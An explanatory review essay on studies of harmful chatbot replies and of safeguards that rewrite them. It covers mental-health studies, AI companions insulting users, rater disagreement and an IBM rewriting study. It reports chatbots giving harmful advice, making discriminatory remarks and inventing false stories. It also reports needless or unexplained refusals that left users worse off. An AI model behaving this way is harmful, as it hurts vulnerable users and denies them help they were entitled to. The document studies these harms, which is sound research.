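Experts may recognize harmful replies more easily than users do. Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 mental health practitioners in Australia between May and August 2024 for *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*, a mixed-methods study. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from what appear to be the same interviews.

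The practitioners watched an 11-minute recording of a chatbot that the researchers had built with GPT-4o. In it, a fictional client named Saman, who had recently moved to Australia from Sri Lanka, sought help for suspected depression. The chatbot assessed him, counselled him and took him through a gratitude exercise. When he said he felt suicidal, it suggested contacting Lifeline, a crisis service. Later, his therapist used the chatbot to write case notes and plan sessions.

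Before and after the recording, the practitioners rated how likely they were to recommend a chatbot to a client. The average rose from 2.09 to 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ten people gave a higher rating afterwards. (The paper's abstract seems to give the number as 19, but ten fits the published averages better.) Four of the ten also said the recording had made them more worried about clients' safety.

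One practitioner said that she was "spooked" by the chatbot's reply to the suicidal client. Another objected that it had only given him a phone number when it could have connected him to the service. A third was happy that it had recognized that his problems were severe and had not rushed to diagnose him. They had all watched the same recording, but some compared the reply with what a good therapist would do, and others perhaps with what they had expected from a machine.

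Worry and willingness to recommend can rise together because they may concern different clients. The question was about "a client" in general, and many practitioners said their answer depended on who the client was. A practitioner who learns that a chatbot can guide a person through a simple exercise but handles a crisis badly may sensibly recommend it to more people with mild stress while becoming more determined to keep it away from anyone at risk. The rating reflects only the greater willingness to recommend it.

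The practitioners also rated whether the benefits of chatbots outweighed the risks. The average fell from 2.59 to 2.46, which was not a significant change. If Goldie and colleagues had asked only about recommending, they might have concluded that the recording reassured people.

Four people are too few to show how common this reaction is. Many participants knew the interviewers, which may have led them to judge the chatbot more kindly, and no comparison group watched a different recording. The explanations are more useful than the numbers because they show a kind of harm that is easy to miss. The practitioners mostly disagreed that chatbots might suggest harmful or illegal activities, rating the statement 1.80 out of 4. They complained that the crisis reply did too little, and a filter that looks for dangerous sentences would find none in it.

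### Accounts from people whom a chatbot hurt

Ordinary users also describe harm from replies that contain nothing offensive. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people, mostly in the US, between July and September 2024. It recruited people who had experience of mental health problems and had felt worse after using a chatbot, so it can't show how often this happens. The survey collected 290 usable accounts, 70% of them about ChatGPT.

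Some of the harm was obvious. A chatbot gave diet plans to someone with an eating disorder, and another suggested that past schizophrenia might explain the noises a person heard at home. Other replies would have looked fine to most readers. One participant asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and received upsetting stories about patients. Another raised a problem with a friend and got a reply so cheerful that it dismissed the worry.

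In about half of the accounts, the experience had interfered with daily life. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. Participants reported these effects from memory, and other things in their lives may have contributed.

The survey was open only to people who had recognised the harm, but some seem to have recognised it late. One participant wrote that talking to AI had seemed "the only way I was being heard", and that they had felt themselves becoming attached to the conversations. Another had come to see an AI's company as "a false sense of friendship" that let them withdraw from their own development. Both might well have said they were satisfied if they had been surveyed during those conversations.

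The same reply can also hurt people in different ways. Chandra and colleagues combined several accounts into short stories about invented users. In one, a chatbot gives a restless man harmful advice about expressing his anger, and he begins to doubt that AI is reliable. In another, a chatbot advises a woman struggling with her body image to "regain discipline", which leads to physical harm. A rater who saw only that advice could reasonably call it harmless.

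Refusals also caused harm. One participant who asked for ways to reduce anxiety became more anxious when the chatbot declined without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem. Yet when Chandra and colleagues held workshops with seven people who had experience of mental health problems, the group wanted chatbots to withdraw from some conversations. One member wanted filters to stop chatbots from giving any medical advice.

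These views conflict less than they appear to. The workshop members wanted a chatbot to acknowledge the person's feelings, ask what they needed, explain what it could not do and suggest other help before it withdrew. The refusal that made a participant's anxiety worse seems to have included little of this. But the workshop members were discussing an invented user, so their views do not show that a gentler refusal would have helped.

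### Insults from AI companions and attempts to correct them

Insults are usually easier to recognize, although people can find it hard to disengage from them. AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024) collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms about companions' discriminatory remarks, then interviewed 20 experienced users. The complaints covered misogyny, racism, and bias about sexuality or gender identity, appearance, disability and money.

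Misogyny appeared in 48 of the 77 posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30, so at least one post counted towards both. The figures don't show which insults are most common, because the researchers picked detailed posts that had started long discussions. The researchers suggest that women may complain most because they are more alert to misogyny, but the companions may also have insulted women more often.

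Harmful answers hurt users even though they knew they were talking to a program. One woman, who had few friends offline, said it felt as if "a friend had betrayed you" when her AI boyfriend suddenly said something discriminatory. Another participant knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem but couldn't give up the happy memories in it. Advice to close the app might suit someone insulted by a search tool, but these users would find it much harder to follow.

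Role-play makes the harm harder to judge. One user had introduced herself as a disabled person on crutches, and during an argument the AI companion threw the crutches out of the window. A villain in a story might do the same without readers thinking that the writer despised disabled people. Some interviewees explained discriminatory remarks this way, seeing the companion as a "cosplayer" whose bias came from its role. Others saw it as a machine or a baby. But the user with the crutches had not asked for a villain, and someone reading the transcript would need to know that to judge the scene.

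Many users tried to change the companion themselves. Fan and colleagues identified seven strategies, which they grouped as technical, argumentative and character-based. Some reasoned with the companion or lectured it, some persuaded it gently and others got angry. In online communities, users also advised each other to change the character's settings or report the problem to the developer.

Users' attempts to correct the AI often fell short of what they hoped for, and Fan and colleagues measured success mainly by users' impressions over a short time. As with false answers, an apology from the AI is weak evidence that it has changed. Different behaviour in a new conversation a week later would be better evidence. Even then, the person it insulted would have had to correct it, and the next user might get the same remark.

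### When raters disagree

Developers pay people to rate answers for safety rather than wait for users to complain. High agreement among raters can be misleading when most items get the same label. For their tests of flattering models, Cheng and colleagues had two trained research assistants judge 388 statements about things people had done or might do. One thought 85% of the actions could cause harm, and the other thought 97% could.

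The two assistants agreed on 85% of the statements. This is little evidence that they shared a standard, because two people choosing "harmful" at random as often as they did would agree on about 83%. The resulting Cohen's kappa is only about 0.12. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything falls into one category, and a program had already picked out most of these statements as problematic, so the low value doesn't mean that the assistants were careless.

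By 2015, Aroyo and Welty had argued that disagreement among raters carries information, challenging researchers who treated it mainly as noise to remove. Recent work on AI safety builds on their view. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rate the safety of AI-generated images, cites evidence that raters draw on their own experiences, cultures and moral intuitions when deciding what is harmful.

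According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that individual rating habits and moral values predicted safety ratings better than broad demographic groups did. Researchers still use background as a substitute because it helps to predict ratings and asking every rater about their values is expensive. The paper's own analysis found that culture mattered even in DIVE and PRISM, two collections of ratings not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

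A panel needs several raters from each group, because one woman can't speak for all women, nor one Indian rater for India. Having several also shows how much people in the same group disagree.

A developer then has to turn the ratings into a decision. Suppose 100 people rate the scene with the crutches from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Ninety have never used crutches and give it a 1, while ten have used them and give it a 5. The average is 1.4. If the developer removes only scenes that average 3 or more, this one stays, even though every rater who has used crutches, like the person it hurt, considers it very harmful.

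Weighting can reverse the result. If the ten crutch users' ratings together count for half, the average rises to exactly 3 and the scene is removed. No statistical test can determine whether half is the right weight, because that depends on whose judgement ought to matter. There is a good case for giving more weight to the people targeted when judging an insult, but it makes more sense to favour physicians when judging a dose of medicine. Preferably, the physicians would not be told whether AI wrote the answer.

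Averaging works well when raters disagree because some of them misread a reply or pressed the wrong button, since these errors tend to cancel out. Asking the same people again can help to distinguish such slips from settled views, because slips will usually disappear. Patterns across many replies can also help. If crutch users repeatedly object to scenes that others accept, they are probably not misreading them all.

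The third option is to preserve the disagreement by keeping every rating, along with any information the raters agreed to give about themselves. This is the better default, even for developers who expect to average the ratings in the end, because they can calculate any average later but can't recover individual ratings from an average.

The system must still either show the scene or hold it back. Small groups also give imprecise results. If three out of ten crutch users object to a reply, the share among all crutch users could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If one group's objection always blocked a reply, the system would withhold much more, including from people like the participant whose anxiety grew worse after a refusal.

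## A mixed-methods study of harmful answers rewritten by a second model

Instead of refusing, a system can have a second model rewrite a harmful answer. In a mixed-methods study from December 2025, IBM researchers asked 57 employees of a multinational company, presumably IBM, to compare such rewrites with the harmful originals. Most preferred the rewrites, but their preference varied widely from question to question.

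### How the rewriting works

The rewriting model receives the user's prompt, the first model's answer and the type of risk, such as social bias. It needs the prompt because the rewrite should still answer the question, and the type of risk specifies what to remove.

One question in the study was whether society should decide who you marry. The first model replied that this was nobody's business but the user's, then added that the user would make a terrible partner anyway. In its rewrite, the second model objected to the suggestion that someone would be a worse partner because of social norms, and said that marriage is a personal decision that deserves respect. The rewrite removed the insult and kept the main point, but it no longer gave a clear "no". A user who saw only the rewrite would also be puzzled by the objection, because it responds to an insult they never read.

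Developers can add a rewriter without retraining the chatbot. The rewriters in the study are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so they are cheap to run but write less well than large models.

A later IBM system identifies the type of risk itself. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, describe a router that sorts each answer into one of six categories of harm or marks it as harmless. Harmless answers go to the user unchanged, and each harmful answer goes to a rewriter trained for its category. The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. But the labels treated as correct came from another IBM program, so the score measures agreement with that program, not with people. The system also corrects only one harm per answer,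 so a reply with both profanity and violent advice may keep one of them.

Rewriters' training may explain why some rewrites lose the point of the original. Campbell and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one harmful and one safe. The safe answer was a separate reply rather than an edit of the harmful one. In one pair, a user asks for help with a psychology question. The harmful reply starts to discuss manipulating someone, while the safe one offers to help and asks what the user wants to know. Training on such pairs teaches a model to write something safe, but does little to teach it to keep the harmless parts of the original. The researchers acknowledge that their rewriters may not keep answers relevant to the prompt.

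Rewriting also depends on finding the harmful answers. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tested a small IBM rewriter that first decides whether an answer needs correcting. On BeaverTails, a public collection of labeled answers to provocative prompts, it flagged 67% of the harmful answers, and 92% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

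These figures look less impressive when harm is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 answers are harmful. At the error rates implied by the BeaverTails results, the system would rewrite about 7 of them, along with about 80 harmless ones. At the error rates from another collection, XSTest, it would rewrite about 8 harmful answers and 16 harmless ones. Ordinary questions are less provocative than those in either collection, so everyday use would probably produce fewer needless rewrites. Even so, many rewrites may replace harmless answers, and any loss of quality would give those users a worse answer with no gain in safety.

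### Twelve questions in two phases

The researchers had chosen their criteria in a workshop. Participants judged:

- fairness, or whether the rewrite was free of bias
- relevance, or whether it addressed the question
- faithfulness, or whether it preserved the key topic of the original
- competence, or whether the rewriter had managed to remove the harm

Each criterion had its own three questions, for a total of 12. In the first phase, participants saw six rewrites without the originals and rated three for fairness and three for relevance. In the second phase, they saw the same six beside the originals, then six new pairs for faithfulness and competence. They chose between the original and the rewrite in each of the 12 pairs, making 684 choices in all.

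Most participants did this online in their own time. Seventeen had moderated sessions, which lasted an hour on average and ended with an interview. The participants wrote 1,083 comments, or 19 each. Two researchers coded the comments and interviews using thematic analysis. Everyone received a voucher for the company's internal store.

The first phase is closer to ordinary use, where people see only the rewrite. The second phase shows which answer people prefer, but users seldom get to choose. Showing them both answers would expose them to the harmful content the safeguard is meant to keep from them.

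The harmful answers were probably also unlike those most users see, because the researchers had apparently instructed the first model to be unfair. When one question asked in which country you would least expect to see a replica of your national flag, the model replied that it couldn't "generate unfair or biased responses", although the question hadn't asked for any.

### What people chose

Participants chose the rewrite 66.8% of the time. The share was 88% for fairness, 66% for removing harm, 63% for relevance and 51% for preserving meaning. Results for individual questions within these groups varied much more.

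| Question | Original answer | Rewrite | Chose the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should you do if your moral values differ from your parents'? | Dismiss their inferior values and tell them they are wrong | Conflicting beliefs are not immoral, and both sides should feel heard | 98% |
| May you kill lions on a safari? | Of course, followed by "just kidding" and praise for wildlife | Yes, if necessary, but killing without provocation could bring severe punishment | 90% |
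| What happened between you and non-cisgender people? | Declines to be negative, then calls some of them overly sensitive | A vague remark about people feeling threatened by opinions | 70% |
| Where are paperbacks cheapest? | Not Amazon, perhaps a garage sale, and buying paperbacks is selfish | Paper books remain popular and are easy to carry | 37% |
| Where would you least expect a replica of your country's flag? | Declines to be biased and says that flags are unique to each country | Advice on how employees can cover for each other at busy times | 9% |

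Only about five of the 57 participants (9%) chose the rewrite in the example that the researchers list under patriotism. The figure was this low because the original was unhelpful but harmless, and the rewrite had nothing to do with flags. The result shows that the rewriter failed badly, but it shows hardly anything about whether people want harm removed from answers about patriotism.

The original answer to the paperback question insults the user but suggests somewhere to shop, while the rewrite is polite but doesn't answer the question. Most people chose the original despite the insult.

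Because each criterion had its own questions, the gap between 88% and 51% may come more from the questions than from the criteria. All three original answers in the fairness group contained an obvious insult or stereotype, such as the claim that children have no self-control around cake. In the faithfulness group, one original answer only objected to a stereotype about one-armed people in advertising, which left little for a rewriter to remove. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to ask about every criterion for every question.

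The 51% for preserving meaning is also hard to interpret. An original preserves its own meaning perfectly, so anyone who took the criterion literally would always have chosen it. About half of the choices went to the rewrite, which suggests many people were judging something else. One participant said that faithfulness overlapped with their idea of relevance.

### What the comments explain

Participants' comments help explain why they sometimes kept a harmful answer. They cared most about whether the answer addressed the question. One participant said, "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help". For a question about which of two universities was more prestigious, for example, the original answer picked one and mocked the other's graduates, while the rewrite said both were good. Several participants preferred an imperfect original to this kind of evasion.

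Evasion can itself count as a safety fault. IBM's criteria for Granite Guardian, its program for checking prompts and answers, include evasiveness, defined as avoiding a question without giving a sufficient reason. A rewriter that removes bias by avoiding the question may therefore replace one fault with another that IBM's own program checks for.

Participants also penalized small errors in grammar and punctuation, which made an answer seem less credible and competent. The rewrites had many such errors. One on diet and age began sensibly but drifted into a long sentence about malnourishment "through poor diets OR dieting themselves!" Some participants may therefore have rejected a rewrite because it was badly written, even if they approved of what it had removed. If the rewrites had been better written, participants might have chosen them more than 66.8% of the time.

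Participants also disliked sarcasm, slang and personal anecdotes, and one said that a reply sounded like a person in a bar. They wanted neutral answers with evidence, or, as one said, "Less anecdotal, more backed by data". But the rewriting model can add anecdotes. When asked why it had chosen its current employer, the first model complained about its mediocre company. The rewrite removed the sour tone but added a false story about graduating from college and joining "XYZ Corporation Inc."

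Stronger models also add material. In *AraDetox* (2026), three native Arabic speakers checked rewrites of offensive posts. Both the GPT and the Gemini models usually removed the offense and kept the intended meaning. However, Gemini added new information in 12% to 18% of cases, and GPT did so in about 24% of its rewrites in Arabic dialects. The checkers could compare each rewrite with the original post, but someone who receives only a rewritten answer would have no easy way to tell what the second model had added.

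Some participants in the IBM study valued being able to see what had changed. One said that this increased their trust, while others noticed that an edit was generic or had altered the meaning. Showing users the full original would defeat the purpose of the rewrite, but the system could add a short note that it had removed an insult, without repeating it. The researchers did not test such a note.

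From the comments and the choices, the researchers derived several measures for training and testing rewriters:

- **Relevance:** the rewrite keeps the information that answers the prompt and adds no hallucinations.
- **Coherence:** it has correct grammar and a logical structure.
- **Faithfulness and factuality:** it stays objective and specific, and doesn't retreat into generalities.
- **Tone:** it avoids sarcasm, slang and human-sounding opinions.
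- **Selective mitigation:** it changes only what is harmful and leaves harmless answers alone.
- **Completeness:** it makes sense on its own.
- **Trade-offs:** the scoring shows when a gain on one measure costs something on another.

The rewritten marriage answer objects to an insult, and the objection makes no sense to anyone who hasn't read the original. Checking for completeness would have caught this. Trade-offs are harder to score because someone has to decide how much relevance to give up for a gain in fairness. The researchers recommend scoring these trade-offs but don't propose weights.

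### Changing only the harmful words

Many participants wanted the rewriter to change only the harmful passage. This would have worked well for the marriage question, where deleting the final sentence removes the insult and leaves a direct answer. It wouldn't have worked for the question about parents, because the whole reply expresses contempt for their values and little would remain once that was removed.

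Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared narrow and broad rewriting. A small model rewrote 60 offensive English texts twice, once changing only the passages marked as harmful and once rewriting the whole sentence. Thirty-one people then judged every pair without knowing which method produced which version. They favored the broad rewrite on 39 texts and the narrow one on 15, with no clear preference on the other six.

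When people preferred the narrow edit, their most common reason (42%) was that the broad rewrite had changed too much. When they preferred the broad rewrite, their most common reason (36%) was that the narrow edit had left too much harm. For example, deleting the swear word from an insult left "You're a waste of space", which is still an insult. In another text, the narrow edit replaced "dumb comment" with "thoughtful comment" but kept the instruction to think before speaking, so the sentence no longer made sense as criticism.

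Broad rewrites beat narrow edits by 26 wins to 1 on the 30 texts that Park classed as mild. On the 30 classed as strong, the two methods were almost level, with 14 wins for narrow edits and 13 for broad rewrites. Nobody independently checked these classes, and Park warns against using them to decide which method to apply.

The IBM participants may still have been right about what they wanted. Park used single sentences written to offend, in which the insult was often the entire message. Chatbot answers are longer and may contain useful information around one bad sentence, so a narrow edit can preserve more. The experiment does show that deleting a rude word often isn't enough, and that a rewriter needs to recognize when a sentence's meaning is harmful.

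The IBM researchers recommend training rewriters on harmless examples and giving each answer a risk score, so that the rewriter changes an answer only when needed. A risk threshold might have stopped the rewriter from turning the flag answer, a needless refusal, into advice about lunch breaks.

### How much 684 choices can show

The IBM researchers report that a preference as strong as 66.8% would almost never arise by chance (p < 2 × 10⁻¹⁶). This calculation treats the 684 choices as independent, but 57 people made 12 choices each, and one person's choices probably resemble each other. For example, someone who strongly dislikes bad grammar may reject one rewrite after another.

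The usual correction divides the number of choices by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of choices per person and *ρ* is the correlation between choices made by the same person. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to AI safety tests, where many prompts come from a few templates and so tend to get similar responses.

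The published results don't include *ρ*, so a reader has to assume a value. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, but those are between members of a group, such as students in a seminar, and one person's choices may be more alike. If *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so the 684 choices carry about as much information as 684 / 2.1 ≈ 326 independent ones.

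The margin of error is therefore larger. With 684 independent choices, the 95% range around 66.8% would run from about 63% to 70%. With 326, it runs from about 62% to 72%. The preference for rewrites remains clear after this correction, so the number of participants was large enough for these 12 questions.

The small number of questions is a bigger problem. If the researchers had left out the question about flags, the share of rewrites chosen for removing harm would have risen from 66% to 94%, and the overall share from 66.8% to 72%. If they had replaced the question about parents with another like the flag question, the share for removing harm would have fallen to 36%. Changing one question could turn a clear success into a clear failure, whereas no single participant could change any of these figures by more than two percentage points.

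Researchers who want to generalize beyond the questions they used have to treat those questions as a sample, just as they do with participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this point about brain-imaging experiments, where researchers routinely compare one set of five pictures or words with another, though they would never compare groups of people that small.

A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of about 50% to 84% for questions like these, so the data barely rule out an even split. The 684 choices give less information than 40 independent ones would. This calculation assumes that the three fairness questions had similar results to one another, as did the three relevance questions. If results also varied within these groups, the range would be wider.

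Recruiting 5,000 more employees would hardly narrow this range, because they would all judge the same 12 rewrites. A better design would use, say, 200 questions and show each participant a different set of 12. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes a statistical model that allows for variation between both people and items. With only 12 items, the model would give a very wide range, but one that reflects the real uncertainty.

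### Lower ratings after seeing the original

Participants rated six rewrites twice for fairness or relevance, first without the original answer and then beside it. Their ratings fell the second time. The drop was statistically significant but probably small, since the researchers also describe the scores as mostly stable. They suggest that seeing the original made people think more critically.

Some comments support this, since participants said the comparison exposed edits that changed the meaning. A rewrite can look worse beside an insulting original because the original shows what the rewrite has lost. For example, a vague reply about two universities may seem reasonable until the reader sees that the original chose one.

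However, the comparison always came second, so repetition alone could have lowered the ratings. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people sometimes give higher ratings early in a study than later, even when nothing relevant has changed, which they call initial elevation. People may also use a scale differently or answer less carefully as they repeat a task. Most of this evidence comes from people who rated their own moods and symptoms many times over several days, so it may not apply to ratings of text given twice. More simply, participants may have noticed more grammar mistakes on a second reading.

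An extra group that rated the same rewrites twice without ever seeing the originals could have separated these explanations. If their ratings fell just as much, repetition would be enough to explain the drop. If their ratings stayed level, seeing the originals probably caused the drop in the study. Showing half of the participants the comparison first would not work as well, because nobody can judge a rewrite afresh after reading the original.

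The cause of the drop matters for how researchers test rewriters. If seeing the originals causes it, tests that show raters only the rewrite will overestimate its quality, because raters can't notice what is missing. If repetition causes it, ratings of rewrites alone are more trustworthy.

### Conflicting results about participants' backgrounds

In the analysis of all 684 choices, participants' native language, experience of working with AI and familiarity with annotation (labeling data for AI systems) had no significant effect, although the study's abstract says that all three significantly influenced participants' evaluations. Native English speakers chose the rewrite 69% of the time and other participants 64%.

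The significant effects come from analyses of single criteria. The study tested three background characteristics and location on four criteria, for a total of 16 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The effect of annotation experience on relevance was on the edge of significance and could easily be a false positive.

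The effect of language on fairness is harder to dismiss (p = 0.0002). The researchers write that non-native speakers were 85% less likely to choose the rewrite. They must mean the odds, because 24 of the 57 participants were non-native speakers, and the rewrite could not have received 88% of all choices if so few of theirs had gone to it. Odds 85% lower would mean that about 96% of native speakers' choices and 78% of non-native speakers' choices went to the rewrite, so both groups clearly favored it. The difference is based on only three questions. It might reflect cultural ideas of fairness, as the researchers suggest, or the difficulty of reading convoluted English.

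The published counts of participants add to the uncertainty. Each participant made 12 choices, so each group should have 12 times as many choices as members. The published counts fit this for location and language but not for the other two characteristics.

| Group | Participants listed | Choices they should have made | Choices listed | Chose the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experience | 49 | 588 | 96 | 62.5% |
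| No AI experience | 8 | 96 | 588 | 67.5% |
| Annotation experience | 6 | 72 | 420 | 66.2% |
| No annotation experience | 51 | 612 | 264 | 67.8% |

The AI-experience counts fit exactly if someone swapped the two rows of choices. The researchers say that people with AI experience were less likely to choose the rewrite, which matches the printed percentages. But if 49 participants had AI experience, they made the 588 choices and were slightly more likely to choose the rewrite.

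Swapping rows doesn't fix the annotation counts, because the 420 and 264 choices correspond to 35 and 22 people, not the 6 and 51 listed. Without the original data, a reader can't tell which figures are wrong. The overall result doesn't depend on them, because the totals add up correctly. The researchers also suggest developing rewriters for specific social and cultural groups, but these data offer little support for that.

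### People and model judges disagree

Developers often use other models to judge rewrites because it is faster and cheaper than asking people. Azmat and colleagues showed panels of three models an original answer and a version from IBM's rewriter, and took the majority vote. The researchers asked one panel which answer was free of harmful content. It chose the rewrite an average of 98.5% to 99.6% of the time across the chatbots that wrote the originals, depending on the collection of prompts. A second panel, of models trained to score answers by human preference, gave the rewrite the higher score 92% to 99% of the time.

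The employees' 66.8% is much lower, but the two studies used different questions and perhaps different versions of the rewriter. The task also differed. A judge who only has to find the harmless answer has no reason to penalize an evasive one, such as advice about lunch breaks in reply to a question about flags.

The model judges in the first panel also agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.28 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The lopsided votes may partly explain the low score, as with the assistants who judged whether actions were harmful. Azmat and colleagues found the lowest agreement for the rewriters that won most often, which fits this explanation.

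Park compared people and models on the same texts. Like the human group, GPT-4o preferred broad rewrites overall, choosing them for 42 of the 60 texts. But on texts where both had a clear preference, they agreed only 67% of the time, hardly more than chance given how often each chose the broad version. GPT-4o's choices also didn't reflect the difference between strong and mild texts. A model judge can therefore match people's overall preference and still poorly predict which rewrite they would prefer for a particular answer.

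### Few tests of false answers

The IBM researchers group hallucinations with harmful content as problems that need safeguards, but their 12 questions mostly concern insults, stereotypes and bad attitudes. Only a few of the original answers contain a claim a reader could look up, such as that Amazon overcharges for everything. None gives a wrong date, a fake source or a false dose. The preference for rewrites is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge corrected hallucinations.

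A rewriter can recognize an insult from the words alone, but correcting a false answer, such as a wrong dose of medicine, requires the right information. If the rewriter receives only the prompt, the answer and the type of risk, it has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may turn a rude false answer into a polite false one. The polite version could do more damage, because the rudeness might have made the reader suspicious.

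A capable model can correct some bad advice by rewriting it. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), gemini-3.5-flash-lite was instructed to rewrite harmful medical answers so that they were accurate and safe, answered the same question, kept the format and tone, stayed close to the original length and gave real advice instead of a referral. The average score for bad advice, assigned by a model judge, fell from 81.0 to 1.7, though 14 rewrites (0.8%) still scored above 50. The instructions cover several faults that the IBM participants complained about, including evasion and loss of content. But the researchers made these rewrites to train other models, and the scores came from a model rather than from patients or doctors.

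The IBM study also doesn't show whether rewriting is better than other safeguards. With one exception, participants compared each rewrite with a harmful answer rather than a refusal, and they never compared one with a fresh answer from a better model. In the role-play experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people were more satisfied with partial answers than with refusals, so they might also prefer a relevant rewrite to a refusal. But on the question about flags, which was the exception in the IBM study, 91% of participants preferred the original refusal to the rewrite.
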